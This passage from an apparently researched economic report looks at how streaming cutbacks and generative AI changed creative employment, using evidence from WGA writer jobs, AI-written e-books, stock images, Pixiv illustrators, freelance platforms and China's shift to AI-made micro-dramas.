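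Production employment peaked in October 2022, one month before the release of ChatGPT, so any count of job losses that starts with the release includes the whole streaming bust. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, blames AI for the loss of 200,000 creative and media jobs in the United States since the release, but AI could not yet make usable film footage when the steepest losses occurred. *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) argues that payroll data do not support blaming ChatGPT for losses in the wider information sector. Otis College concludes that AI was not the main cause of recent creative job losses in California, though it may have played a larger part in the 2026 layoffs at Disney, Netflix and Skydance.

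### Do savings reach subscribers?

Streaming prices rose while companies cut their spending on programmes. Disney+ cost $6.99 a month at its launch in 2019 and $18.99 without advertisements by late 2025, and S&P Global found steady increases even in the cheapest plans. Companies used the savings to reduce losses and then to make profits. This is only indirect evidence on whether companies pass savings from cheaper production on to customers, because investors had subsidised the unusually low early prices and most of the savings came from making fewer series, which also left subscribers with less to watch.

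A more general reason to expect low pass-through is that a series, unlike cloth, costs the same to make however many people watch it. Cheaper production therefore does not lower the cost of serving one more subscriber. Suppose a service would have 10.5 million subscribers at $14 a month, 10 million at $15 and 9.2 million at $16. Revenue peaks at $150 million a month with the $15 price, compared with about $147 million at either of the others. If the service's monthly programme bill falls from $100 million to $70 million, its profit rises by $30 million at every price, so $15 is still the most profitable.

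Competition could change this. Cheaper production might allow new services to start, and existing ones might then have to cut prices to keep subscribers. So far, competition has mostly led to cheaper plans that require subscribers to watch advertisements.

Lower costs could also create work without any change in price. A service orders a series when it expects the series to attract or keep enough subscribers to cover its cost. A series that would bring in $20 million is worth making for $15 million but not for $30 million. Cheaper production would therefore make more series worth ordering. The increase would depend on how many ideas for series would bring in more than the new cost but less than the old one. The boom of the 2010s provides little evidence about this effect, because companies were then willing to order series that lost money.

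### Junior writers and small rooms

Many television writers used to learn on the job. On a network drama, a group of writers worked together in a writers' room for most of the year. They planned the season, divided up the episodes and kept writing while the early ones were being filmed. The most junior member, the staff writer, learned how experienced colleagues fixed a weak story. Writers often went to the set for their own episodes and saw how a scene had to change when a location fell through or an actor struggled with a line. Many writers who later ran their own series learned how to do it this way.

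Short streaming seasons gave junior writers less paid work and far fewer chances to learn. In what writers call a mini-room, a service might hire a few writers for ten or twelve weeks to plan a series and draft the scripts before deciding whether to make the show. By the time filming started months later, the junior writers' contracts had usually ended, and the showrunner, the head writer who also manages the production, rewrote the scripts alone. Ten writers working for 40 weeks get a total of 400 weeks of paid work, while five working for 12 weeks get 60.

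The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, counts jobs by level. Its junior category covers staff writers and the two grades of story editor above them.

| | 2018–19 | 2019–20 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series covered by the union | 345 | 345 | 362 | 228 |
| Junior jobs | 795 | 741 | 824 | 446 |
| Mid-level jobs | 708 | 649 | 720 | 421 |
| Senior jobs | 1,508 | 1,332 | 1,594 | 952 |
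| Jobs per series | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 8.0 |

Junior jobs fell by 46% in the last of these seasons and senior jobs by 40%. The junior share of all jobs slipped only from 26% to 25%. Beginners lost work mainly because there were fewer series. If the average series had kept employing 8.7 writers, the total number of jobs would still have fallen by about 1,160, or 88% of the actual loss. The strike also shortened that season.

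These figures are not enough to determine whether small rooms have harmed beginners. They count a ten-week job the same as a forty-week one, and they leave out time on set and development rooms for series that never aired. Staff writers are not always beginners, since many first spend years as assistants in the room, and the table does not include assistants' jobs. The union later counted at least 380 junior positions on newer series and in development rooms, but that count is partial and not comparable with the figures above.

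Film writing also contracted, although the number of union-covered films released barely changed, from 198 in 2022 to 197 in 2024. Between the first three quarters of 2022 and the same period in 2024, the number of working screenwriters fell by 15%, from 1,947 to 1,651, while their total earnings fell by only 6%. Studios pay for many scripts that they never film, so they can cut this work long before it affects the number of releases. Average earnings per working screenwriter rose by about 10%, so those who lost work had probably been earning less than average. Some may have been newcomers, but the union's figures do not show how experienced they were.

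More recent figures show no recovery. In 2025, 27% fewer members of the union's western branch reported any earnings than at the 2022 peak, according to Deadline figures summarised by WorldPing. Experienced people are competing for the remaining work. Pixie Wespiser, a 62-year-old production manager who had worked on 36 series, told the Wall Street Journal in a story carried by To Vima that she was having her first year without a show since 1989.

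The contract that ended the 2023 writers' strike gives writers some protection against small writers' rooms. A series of seven to twelve episodes generally needs at least five writers once a company has ordered it, unless one person writes every script. Companies must also keep some writers on during filming. These rules preserve a few places to learn on each series, but companies can still order fewer series.

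## Books, illustrations and stock images under generative AI

The streaming boom came from higher spending, whereas generative AI has directly cut the cost of writing a book or making a picture. Online shops already let anyone sell the result. Books and still images were the first creative markets affected, because AI models could produce passable text and pictures well before usable film footage.

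### Three times as many e-books

Between 2020 and mid-2022, about 100,000 new English-language e-books appeared on Amazon each month. By late 2025 there were more than 300,000 a month. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, link the increase to the spread of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. According to an earlier revision of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), they counted releases with Amazon's search tool, then ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text and has done well in independent tests. The share of new books with AI text rose from almost zero in 2022 to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

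These shares are close to what they would be if AI accounted for all the growth since 2022, so the number of books written without AI hardly changed. Growth was fastest in practical non-fiction. Amazon gained nine times as many travel books and five times as many self-help books in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022.

Almost all of this increase happened outside traditional publishing, where a book provides work for editors, designers and publicists as well as its author. According to Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026), traditionally published titles in the United States rose by 10% between 2022 and 2025, while self-published titles rose by 43.5%. The rise in self-published titles is still far below Amazon's threefold increase, probably because many people who publish only on Amazon never get an ISBN, the industry's standard identification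 number.

Most of the new books found few readers. In the sample, books with AI text averaged 5.9 reader ratings, and those without it averaged 81.9. After adjusting for category and age, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate the difference at 61%. Most of this difference reflects which authors use AI. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, the less successful ones used it more. When the same author published books with and without AI, the gap was a little over a third as large. It also narrowed each year, apparently because the models improved.

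Reimers and Waldfogel followed everyone who published in eight narrow categories, including fantasy, world history and economics, and found that authors who had started publishing before ChatGPT released more books from 2024 onwards. In the latest revision, these authors' output of books without AI text stayed stable, so the increase came from books with AI text. This is reassuring about displacement, but their incomes could still fall. An author whose books each sell a third fewer copies can keep publishing at the same rate for years, especially if writing was never their main source of income.

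### The shrinking gain to readers

Estimates of how much readers benefit from the larger supply of books have fallen sharply as the research progressed. In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that the extra books had raised readers' benefit by 21%, and would raise it by 53% if output stayed at three times its old level. By May, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gave about 5% and 10% for the same two comparisons. That month's revision of the paper used a different method and found gains of 0.4% for books released in 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. The latest abstract calls the gain modest and gives no number.

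All the versions use a model in which each reader picks the most appealing book available or does something else. A new book benefits readers a lot if it appeals to people who would not otherwise have read anything, and little if it replaces a similar book. The first version compared all the books of 2020–2022 with all those of 2023–2025, so anything else that changed between those periods counted as an effect of AI. The May revision used AI detection to remove only the AI books and estimated how much worse off readers would be without them. Its estimate for 2025 ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how similar readers consider new books to be. The revision also assumes that the same human-written books would have appeared with or without AI.

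The gain is small for a market that tripled in size, and it came from books with modest readerships. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than before. Some AI books have still sold unexpectedly well, which is similar to what Aguiar and Waldfogel found in recorded music, where cheap entry was valuable because nobody could predict the hits.

### What happened to writers' earnings

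Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion from sales data in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They examined 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They used daily sales figures from one of the five largest publishers and ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample and earned 11% of the revenue in their first three months. Their share of all copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

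In *AI-Assisted Writing*, a summary for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass reports the study's most quoted figures: the catalogue grew 38-fold while quarterly sales grew only sevenfold. Much of that gap arises because the sample contains no books from before 2023, so the catalogue starts from nothing. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have been 13 times its initial size by early 2026. Most of those books would also have been past their best-selling months, which lowers average sales with or without AI.

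A fairer test compares books at the same age. Chakrabarty and colleagues totaled each book's earnings from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale, excluding books that sold no copies. Average earnings fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Among books with no AI text, they fell in seven of eight, so low-earning AI titles cannot fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy and horror, the genre AI reached last, where average earnings for books with no AI text rose 35%.

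This pattern fits the claim that AI books reduced other authors' earnings, but does not prove it. Genres rise and fall in popularity for many reasons, and average earnings went up in 2024 before dropping. Some successful novelists may also have begun using AI for a few passages, which would have moved their earnings out of the group of books without AI and lowered its average.

The way Amazon pays authors makes the claim more plausible. Many of these books belong to Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that gives readers access to millions of titles for $12 a month. Amazon pays authors from a shared fund according to how many pages people read, so reading an AI romance reduces what other authors receive. Books without AI outsold AI books by a smaller margin in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited. But the sales data do not separate subscription reading from purchases, so the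 study cannot show that the fund is the reason.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Reimers and Waldfogel ask whether readers have more books they like and whether established authors still publish, while Chakrabarty and colleagues ask what the average book earns. If spending on books grows more slowly than the number of books worth buying, readers gain and the average author earns less.

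The samples also differ. Reimers and Waldfogel covered every category, including little-read travel guides, and counted a book as AI if its preview contained any AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues covered only genre fiction and excluded books with virtually no sales. By the looser definition, 37% of the books in their sample contained AI text.

One conflict remains, over how books written without AI have fared. Reimers and Waldfogel found that these books attracted about as many readers in 2025 as before, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found that they earned less. Both results could hold if prices fell, or if the decline was limited to self-published fiction. Reimers and Waldfogel also had to project how many ratings recent books would collect over six years, and that projection may be too high. Actual sales are better evidence of writers' incomes than projected ratings, at least in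 the genres Chakrabarty and colleagues studied.

### A few AI authors earn a great deal

Some people earn a lot from AI books. The most successful byline in the sales data brought in $1.7 million in a year from eight titles, and the top book sold 80,431 copies for $643,000, before Amazon's commission. By contrast, Krass reports that some of the 445 books Bill Johns has on sale, all written by ChatGPT, have never sold a copy. Johns tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows.

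The romance author Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 of each. At $4 a copy and a 70% royalty, that would come to $140,000, which is a good income but would support only one person. A traditional publisher releasing 200 novels would pay 200 authors, many of them poorly, as well as editors and cover artists.

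Most authors who kept using AI increased their output. Of 385 authors who released further AI books after their first, 287 published more per month than before. The top quarter of these authors still produced 60% of the books.

### A stock-image shop that let AI in

It is hard to know what the book market would have looked like without AI. A large online shop for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists use, provides a better comparison. In December 2022 it announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, but it kept them out of searches for brands such as Starbucks and Chanel because of legal concerns. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists to compare searches that allowed AI images with searches that did not, before and after the change. It treats the difference in growth between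 the two groups as the effect of AI.

Goldberg (2026) presented a newer version of the research, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, in May. It revises the estimates but not their direction.

| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
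| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold that were made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Customers bought many more images although the price did not change. They pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and every image costs the same. In Bessen's model, sales grow because prices fall, but here a wider choice was enough. By Goldberg and Lam's measures, the new images were more varied and slightly better than those already on sale. This is unusually clear evidence that cheaper production can expand a market without lower prices. It is less clear that people bought more stock images overall, since some customers may have switched from competing shops.

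The gains went to artists who used AI. Output grew faster than sales, so by the newer estimates the average new image sold about 23% less often. Sales of images made without AI fell in almost the same proportion as the number of artists making them, so those who continued without AI sold roughly as much each as before. The drop in sales came mainly from artists leaving that group, and Reimers and Waldfogel point out that some of those who left may have started using AI. A photographer who switched counts as crowded out in this table but may be earning more.

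When AI replaces a photo shoot, models can lose work as well as photographers. A traditional picture of a frustrated driver at a petrol station might involve paying a model and travelling to the location, while an AI version needs only someone to write and refine a prompt. The artist's payment per image is small either way. In Goldberg and Lam's example, a $30 plan covers ten images, and the artist gets $1 each time a customer uses one.

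The method has two weaknesses. First, it compares quite different markets: before the change, 82% of new images in the brand searches sold, compared with only 24% in the others. Second, the shop doesn't publish sales figures, so Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold. This second weakness is less serious because buyers want pictures that nobody else has used, and most images sell at most once.

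### Illustrators and the loss of attention

Illustrators lost share to AI even where pictures were free to view. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post anime- and manga-style work. In October 2022 an American company launched NovelAI, an image generator that was particularly good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. Within weeks, AI accounted for 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics, because the software could not keep a character consistent from one panel to the next.

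Kim and colleagues found that illustrators who did not use AI posted 10.1% fewer pictures after the launch, relative to a comparison group of comic artists. The drop was 14.3% among illustrators who linked to a page where they sold subscriptions or other work. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Artists on Pixiv depend on that attention because they earn money by persuading viewers to subscribe or commission a picture. The decline was larger for artists who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon characters. The most exposed artists began drawing characters from a wider range of series.

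Fewer than 0.5% of Pixiv's established artists adopted AI, whereas a 2025 survey cited by Reimers and Waldfogel found that 45% of authors used it to help with their work. This may be why established authors published more and established illustrators posted less. A novelist can use a language model for an outline or a difficult scene and still write the book, but early image generators produced finished pictures, leaving little to do for someone who enjoyed drawing. Comics were protected because early image models were poor at keeping a character's appearance consistent, and newer models are much better at it.

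### Saving time instead of improving the picture

In visual effects, studios used faster tools to order more elaborate shots, which kept crews busy, but illustrators given AI in an experiment mostly chose to finish early. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) recruited 219 professional and student artists in 2024 and asked each to illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each passage. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 could use Tiamat, a Chinese image generator, while the other 51 again worked without AI. The artists received 100 yuan for taking part and competed for prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

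Chen and colleagues recorded the artists at work and had experts score the pictures at 15-minute intervals. With AI, the average picture after 15 minutes was as good as one that had taken an hour by hand. The AI pictures stopped improving measurably after about an hour, while the hand-drawn ones kept getting better for roughly two hours. Access to AI cut the time artists spent by 24 minutes on average. Average quality rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

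| Artists who used AI, compared with their first picture | Share |
|---|---|
| Spent less time | 77% |
| Produced a better picture | 64% |
| Produced a worse picture | 36% |
| Produced a worse picture and spent less time | 30% |

With or without AI, the artists tended to stop when the last 15 minutes of work had improved the picture very little. Those using AI reached that point sooner; they had not become lazier. AI also made drawing skill matter less. Among artists who worked without AI both times, those who did well on the first picture usually did well on the second. Among AI users, that link almost disappeared. The weakest artists seemed to improve the most, although the difference was not statistically significant.

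The experiment suggests that a cheaper tool preserves work through reinvestment in quality only if extra hours still make the product noticeably better. Computer animation met that condition because audiences could see the added detail. Tiamat did not, because it produced a detailed picture immediately and gave artists little control over the details afterwards. Newer tools allow much more precise changes, which could make extra work worthwhile again.

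The artists were also paid a fixed fee, so any time they saved was their own. A film studio competing on spectacle has a reason to put what it saves into more work, but a client who needs a picture for a company newsletter does not.

### Fewer commissions

Online freelance platforms show most directly what happened to paid work, because clients post jobs there. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked freelancers on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Compared with people in less exposed trades, writers and editors got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Designers and illustrators had similar losses after the image generators of 2022 came out. A record of good work did not protect freelancers, and there were signs that the best of them lost the most.

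Demand fell further when measured by the number of jobs advertised. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, examined more than a million postings from 2021 to 2023. After image generators became available, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to jobs that AI could not yet do. Postings for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release. The remaining writing and coding jobs required slightly more skills and paid a little better, which suggests that clients had begun doing the simplest tasks themselves. The two studies are compatible, since freelancers who lose one kind of job can apply for others. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, cite earlier research in which freelancers applied for a wider variety of work after generative AI arrived.

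Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, sorted job postings into 116 types of skill. Demand for skills that a language model could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its previous trend, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for skills that complement AI held up better and in some cases rose sharply. Postings for chatbot development, for example, almost tripled. Even in these growing fields, clients generally wanted fewer novices.

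The evidence on whether experience protects freelancers is mixed. Hui and colleagues found that strong freelancers were no safer than weak ones, whereas Teutloff and colleagues found that beginners were losing out, as payroll studies of young workers also suggest. Both could be right, since AI may narrow the quality gap between good and average illustrators, as it did in the experiment with Tiamat, while clients who still hire a person look for specialised knowledge. Many freelancers also earn their first reviews through small, quick jobs such as a logo or a blog post, so losing those jobs would hurt beginners even if average earnings held steady. All three studies cover roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, when models were much weaker than those of 2026, and none covers clients who hire outside freelance platforms.

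The fall in commissions is also evidence of output that sales data don't include. A café owner who used to pay $50 for a poster can now make ten versions with a prompt and print one. There are more pictures than before, but these aren't sold and nobody is paid to draw them. The number of stock image sales rose enough to give AI users new income, and a few prolific authors did very well in books. Neither market created many jobs for anyone else, because the person who writes the prompt can usually do without an illustrator, an editor or a photographic model.

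## Chinese micro-dramas before and after AI video

Filming even a cheap drama takes a cast and a crew. Chinese micro-dramas, serials made for phones with episodes of a minute or two, were the first large market in which AI replaced the cast and crew. In 2025 producers still filmed thousands of them with live actors. In 2026 the monthly number of new titles rose about twentyfold, and AI generated most of them.

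### The live-action boom

Micro-drama revenue grew from less than 1 billion yuan in 2020 to about 100 billion (roughly $15 billion) in 2025, according to *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University report by 张, 蒋 and colleagues. The 2025 total was about twice what Chinese cinemas took. Most viewers watch for free, and the platforms share advertising revenue with producers. One of the biggest platforms, Hongguo, belongs to ByteDance, which also owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

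A crew of 60 to 90 people typically filmed a serial in five to ten days, whereas a conventional Chinese television drama employs more than 200 people for much longer. The next shoot began almost at once, so one camera operator could work on dozens of titles a year. Zhengzhou specialised in modern stories, while Hengdian, China's largest film base, specialised in costume dramas. Hengdian hosted 4,016 micro-drama crews in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before.

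The boom also gave newcomers a way into the film business. About half the actors had no formal training. Extras earned 80 to 150 yuan a day and could move up to small speaking parts at 200 to 600 yuan. Jiang Yichen, a director interviewed in *AI冲击下的横店* (刘, 2026), began as an extra, turned to directing micro-dramas in 2023 and has since made 35.

Producers spent more on each title as the market grew. 新民周刊 (2025) reported that the usual cost rose from 100,000 to 200,000 yuan to between 700,000 and 800,000, while medium-sized companies went from releasing one title a week to five or six. Other reports put the cost in 2025 at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, so the rise may have been smaller. Either way, employment was growing because demand was growing, not because production had become cheaper. The same was true of the streaming boom.

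Zhang and colleagues estimate that 690,000 people worked directly on micro-dramas in 2025: 450,000 crew members and writers, 32,000 main actors and 207,000 extras. They worked 36.85 million days in total, or about 53 days each. If a full-time year is 250 days, that equals about 147,000 full-time workers. China has no official statistics on this workforce, so the team based its estimate on interviews, site visits and its own assumptions.

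In *China's Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI*, Ma cites a much lower count of 219,000 direct jobs from an industry body, the China Netcasting Services Association. The count appears beside the market's revenue for 2024, so it probably describes that year, when the market was half the size. Doubling it to 438,000 closes almost half of the gap. Casual workers may account for much of the rest, because 张 and colleagues include extras who worked only a few days, and the association may have counted only regular jobs.

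### Cheaper titles and fewer guarantees

In February 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a model that generates realistic video from written instructions. Chen Hao, a visual effects artist in Wuxi, told Sixth Tone that one click could sometimes beat two or three days of his own work (*Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One*, 2026). Producers no longer had to hire actors or rent sets.

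Estimates of the saving vary. Ma's comes from a producer in Xi'an who used to spend more than 300,000 yuan on actors alone. 新浪财经's *杨紫吐槽“横店坏马多”，背后真相更扎心* (2026) gives a similar estimate from an industry insider. Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Calls for a New AI Crew* quotes a company in Henan province, and Xu (2026), in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year*, cites a Chinese trade column.

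| Source | Cost with live actors (yuan) | Cost with AI (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ma, 80 episodes | over 400,000 | just over 100,000 |
| 新浪财经, 80 episodes | about 500,000 | about 150,000 |
| Sixth Tone, average drama at one company | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Xu, 100 minutes | 500,000 to 1 million | 50,000 to 100,000 |

Production with AI also takes far less time. A team can finish a 100-episode series in three days, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026), and some creators work alone.

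Some companies saved less than they expected. The same instructions produce a different clip each time, so staff may have to generate a shot many times before one fits. 央广网's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026) reports that several companies tried AI, decided that the low cost was an illusion and went back to filming about 90% of each new drama.

In the same month as the Seedance release, Hongguo withdrew support from many live-action producers. According to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026), Hongguo had spent 2.5 billion yuan in 2025 on guaranteed payments of 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per title, enough to cover a producer's costs. Hongguo then set higher profit targets and ended the guarantees for mid-tier companies. 张 and colleagues also describe guaranteed payments by platforms but do not give the amounts.

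Output then grew rapidly. The head of China's broadcasting regulator said that nearly 550,000 micro-dramas, or about 1,800 a day, came out in the first ten months of 2026. That was almost 17 times as many as in all of 2025, and more than 94% of them were made by AI (财新网's *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (2026)).

### How far did live-action filming fall?

The number of micro-drama crews working in Hengdian fell 78%, from 150 in August 2025 to 33 in May 2026, according to 新浪财经. *读懂横店的转身* (沈, 傅 and 张, 2026) reports that new shoots there fell by three-quarters in the first quarter. A director working there told 刘 in November that there were still 60% to 70% fewer crews than a year earlier.

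The official count of titles seems to contradict this. If AI made 94% of 550,000 titles, people made at most 33,000 without it. *广电总局：中国微短剧用户规模达8.5亿，月活用户超过6亿* (杨, 2026) gives the same figure as the total for all of 2025.

The industry association's figures are even harder to believe. They imply that non-AI titles jumped from 6,000 in the first quarter to 86,000 in the second. The association presented this as a recovery in live action, whose share of releases had risen to nearly 40%, according to 中国新闻网's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026). But at 60 people and five days per shoot, 86,000 titles would take 26 million workdays. The industry would have had to do 70% as much work in three months as it did in all of 2025, while many of its studios stood empty.

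Xu points out that the two official counts cannot both be right. Given the association's figures for January to June, AI's share for the first ten months could be at most 83%, even if every title from July to October were AI-made. Xu suspects that the two bodies classify animated comics differently, and neither seems to have published a definition.

Delays between filming and release explain part of the conflict. The research firm DataEye counted 5,161 new live-action titles on Douyin in February, about 2,800 in May and little more than 1,000 in June. Liu Zun, who heads its research institute, told 刘 that some of the April and May releases had been awaiting release since before the downturn. Release counts therefore stayed high for months after crews had stopped filming.

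Counts of shoots are better evidence of work, but they have problems too. Hengdian received 1,499 micro-drama crews in the first five months of 2026, which 刘 describes as at least 50% fewer than a year earlier. That is about 300 a month, only 10% below the 2025 monthly average of 335. If the 50% fall is right, about 3,000 of the 4,016 crews in 2025 came before June, which doesn't fit with the crowds that August. The two totals may cover different kinds of production. Given the empty studios and the collapse in pay as well, a fall of 50% to 80% seems likely.

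### Total work before and after

Estimating total work requires knowing how much labour went into live-action titles before AI, how much live-action filming remains, and how much labour each AI title takes.

The 36.85 million workdays in 2025 average about 1,100 for each of the 33,000 titles. That is a little higher than the 300 to 900 workdays that 60 to 90 people would work in five to ten days, but writing and editing add to that range. At the 2025 rate, ten months would provide 30.7 million workdays.

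The table uses three scenarios for 2026, in which live-action work falls by 50%, 70% or 80%, in line with the number of shoots. About 517,000 of the 550,000 titles were made with AI. Nobody has measured the labour that went into them, so the table uses an assumed five-day week for one, three or six people, which is 5, 15 or 30 workdays per title. Six is the size of the team behind a hit series that produces 100 episodes a week.

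| Estimate for ten months of 2026 | Live-action workdays | AI workdays | Total | Change from 2025 rate | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (shoots down 80%, 5 days per AI title) | 6.1 million | 2.6 million | 8.7 million | −72% | 42,000 |
| Middle (down 70%, 15 days) | 9.2 million | 7.8 million | 17.0 million | −45% | 81,000 |
| High (down 50%, 30 days) | 15.4 million | 15.5 million | 30.9 million | none | 148,000 |

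Only the high estimate gives a full offset, and it is the least plausible of the three. Thirty workdays at the lowest advertised pay for AI film jobs, 8,000 yuan a month, would cost more than 11,000 yuan. A cheap title's budget could hardly cover both that and computing.

Under the middle assumptions, producers would have to make about 74 AI titles to provide as much work as one live-action title. They made about 27 for each live-action title that disappeared, so a twentyfold increase in output did not make up for the fall in labour per title.

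If live-action titles took half as many workdays as the Peking University figure implies, the loss in the middle estimate would shrink from 45% to about 20%, and the high estimate would become a gain of 50%. The calculation also treats all work in 2025 as live action, although producers already used some AI that year. A loss is the most likely result, but its size is very uncertain.

### Actors, crews and studios

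Those who still found work earned less. By July, pay had fallen by more than half for leading actors and by more than 80% for mid-level ones, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, which Chen (2026) cites in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*. Jiang Yichen's daily fee as a director dropped from 5,000–6,000 yuan to 2,000–3,000.

| Hengdian performers | Daily pay before | Daily pay in 2026 |
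|---|---|---|
| Extra | 80 to 150 yuan | about 90 yuan in modern dramas |
| Bit part with three lines | 400 yuan | 150 to 200 yuan |
| Featured performer | up to 600 yuan | 300 yuan |

Extras' daily pay changed the least, perhaps because it was already so low. They mostly lost days of work, and some waited ten days for a job. Wang Yulu, who usually plays maidservants, told 沈 and colleagues that she used to get two or three roles a month and now had to wait two months for one. She has opened a café. Others in Hengdian drive taxis, deliver food or sell snacks.

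Some actors now play characters in theme parks. Luo Xinyuan, 21, told Chen that she works nearly 13 hours a day in the summer season but worries less about finding her next job. Companies have also bought permanent rights to actors' faces for 100 to 1,500 yuan each, according to 央广网. An actor who sells these rights may give up years of possible roles for a few days' pay.

Studios lost business in all three cities. In Hengdian, nearly 80% of studios stood empty at the worst point, and a building that once held more than 30 crews at a time was down to one. Ma reports that by March, a film base in Xi'an that used to have seven or eight crews had two, one of them at a 40% discount.

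Hengdian now also sells filming to tourists, who dress up and act out short scenes under a professional director. On the busiest day of the October holiday, the business had 70 to 80 orders and bookings. Some customers reported paying 388 yuan. At that price, 80 orders would bring in about 31,000 yuan, less than a tenth of the budget of one live-action micro-drama.

### Card pullers and self-taught producers

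AI production has created jobs too. Advertised vacancies for AI video editors were 179% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, CCTV reported. Companies also hire "card pullers", who write prompts, generate clips and choose the ones that match the characters and plot. The name comes from opening packs of random cards in video games. AI film jobs typically pay 8,000 to 20,000 yuan a month, according to Sixth Tone.

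Even the bottom of that range is about 380 yuan per working day, four times what an extra in a modern drama earns. The work should also be steadier than acting, if the company survives. But a percentage rise in vacancies doesn't show how many people got jobs, because the starting number may have been small. The middle estimate above implies about 37,000 full-time equivalent jobs in AI work, compared with 147,000 in live action before the change.

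Many of the new recruits never studied film. Sixth Tone describes one who had trained to restore ancient artefacts and another who had trained to design landscapes. These jobs are open to beginners, but not necessarily to those who lost work in Hengdian. Extras can start without any computer skills, while companies hiring for AI roles recruit mainly from design, animation and information technology.

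The new studios also need experienced staff. At Qidian Interactive, the studio in Wuxi where Chen Hao works, former animators, lighting artists and cinematographers are turning their knowledge into prompts and presets for an AI production system. An executive there wants every employee to be able to make a drama alone. If the system works, future recruits will need to know less about lighting or animation, and the studio will need fewer people per title.

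A few amateurs have been very successful. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, about soldiers who travel back a thousand years, has had more than 4 billion views. Its six makers include a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, and the lead planner, aged 54, taught himself to generate video. Three people born after 2000 made *The Inverse Zone*, a monster series whose first three episodes each got more than a million likes. One of them said that live-action filming had been too expensive for small teams (Li and Li, 2026, *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*).

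Another hit shows how little employment such a success can bring. A creator with no film training made the science-fiction series *Guixu* alone for about 200,000 yuan, and it reached 100 million views. Nearly the whole budget went on computing power, which cost 2,000 yuan a minute, or 192,000 yuan for 12 episodes of about eight minutes each.

### Did viewers want twenty times as many?

Most people already watched micro-dramas for free, so cheaper production could attract them only with more choice or better dramas, not lower prices. Total revenue is still growing, but more slowly. Xinhua's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) reports a forecast of more than 120 billion yuan for 2026, about a fifth more than in 2025, when revenue roughly doubled. 张 and colleagues had expected it to double again.

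If titles keep appearing at the same rate until December, average revenue per new title will fall from about 3 million yuan in 2025 to about 180,000 yuan, a drop of 94%. Both figures include the platforms' share and revenue from older titles, so producers receive much less per new title.

AI titles may also have taken revenue from live-action ones. DataEye expects AI micro-dramas to bring in 40 billion yuan in 2026. If both forecasts are right, everything else will earn about 80 billion, a fifth less than in 2025. DataEye also reports that AI titles had already earned 22 billion yuan by the end of May. Its forecast therefore implies that their average monthly revenue will fall from 4.4 billion yuan to 2.6 billion for the rest of the year, so the forecast may be out of date. Sales abroad are growing faster, by a projected 67% in 2026, and AI titles made up more than 60% of exported micro-dramas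 by September.

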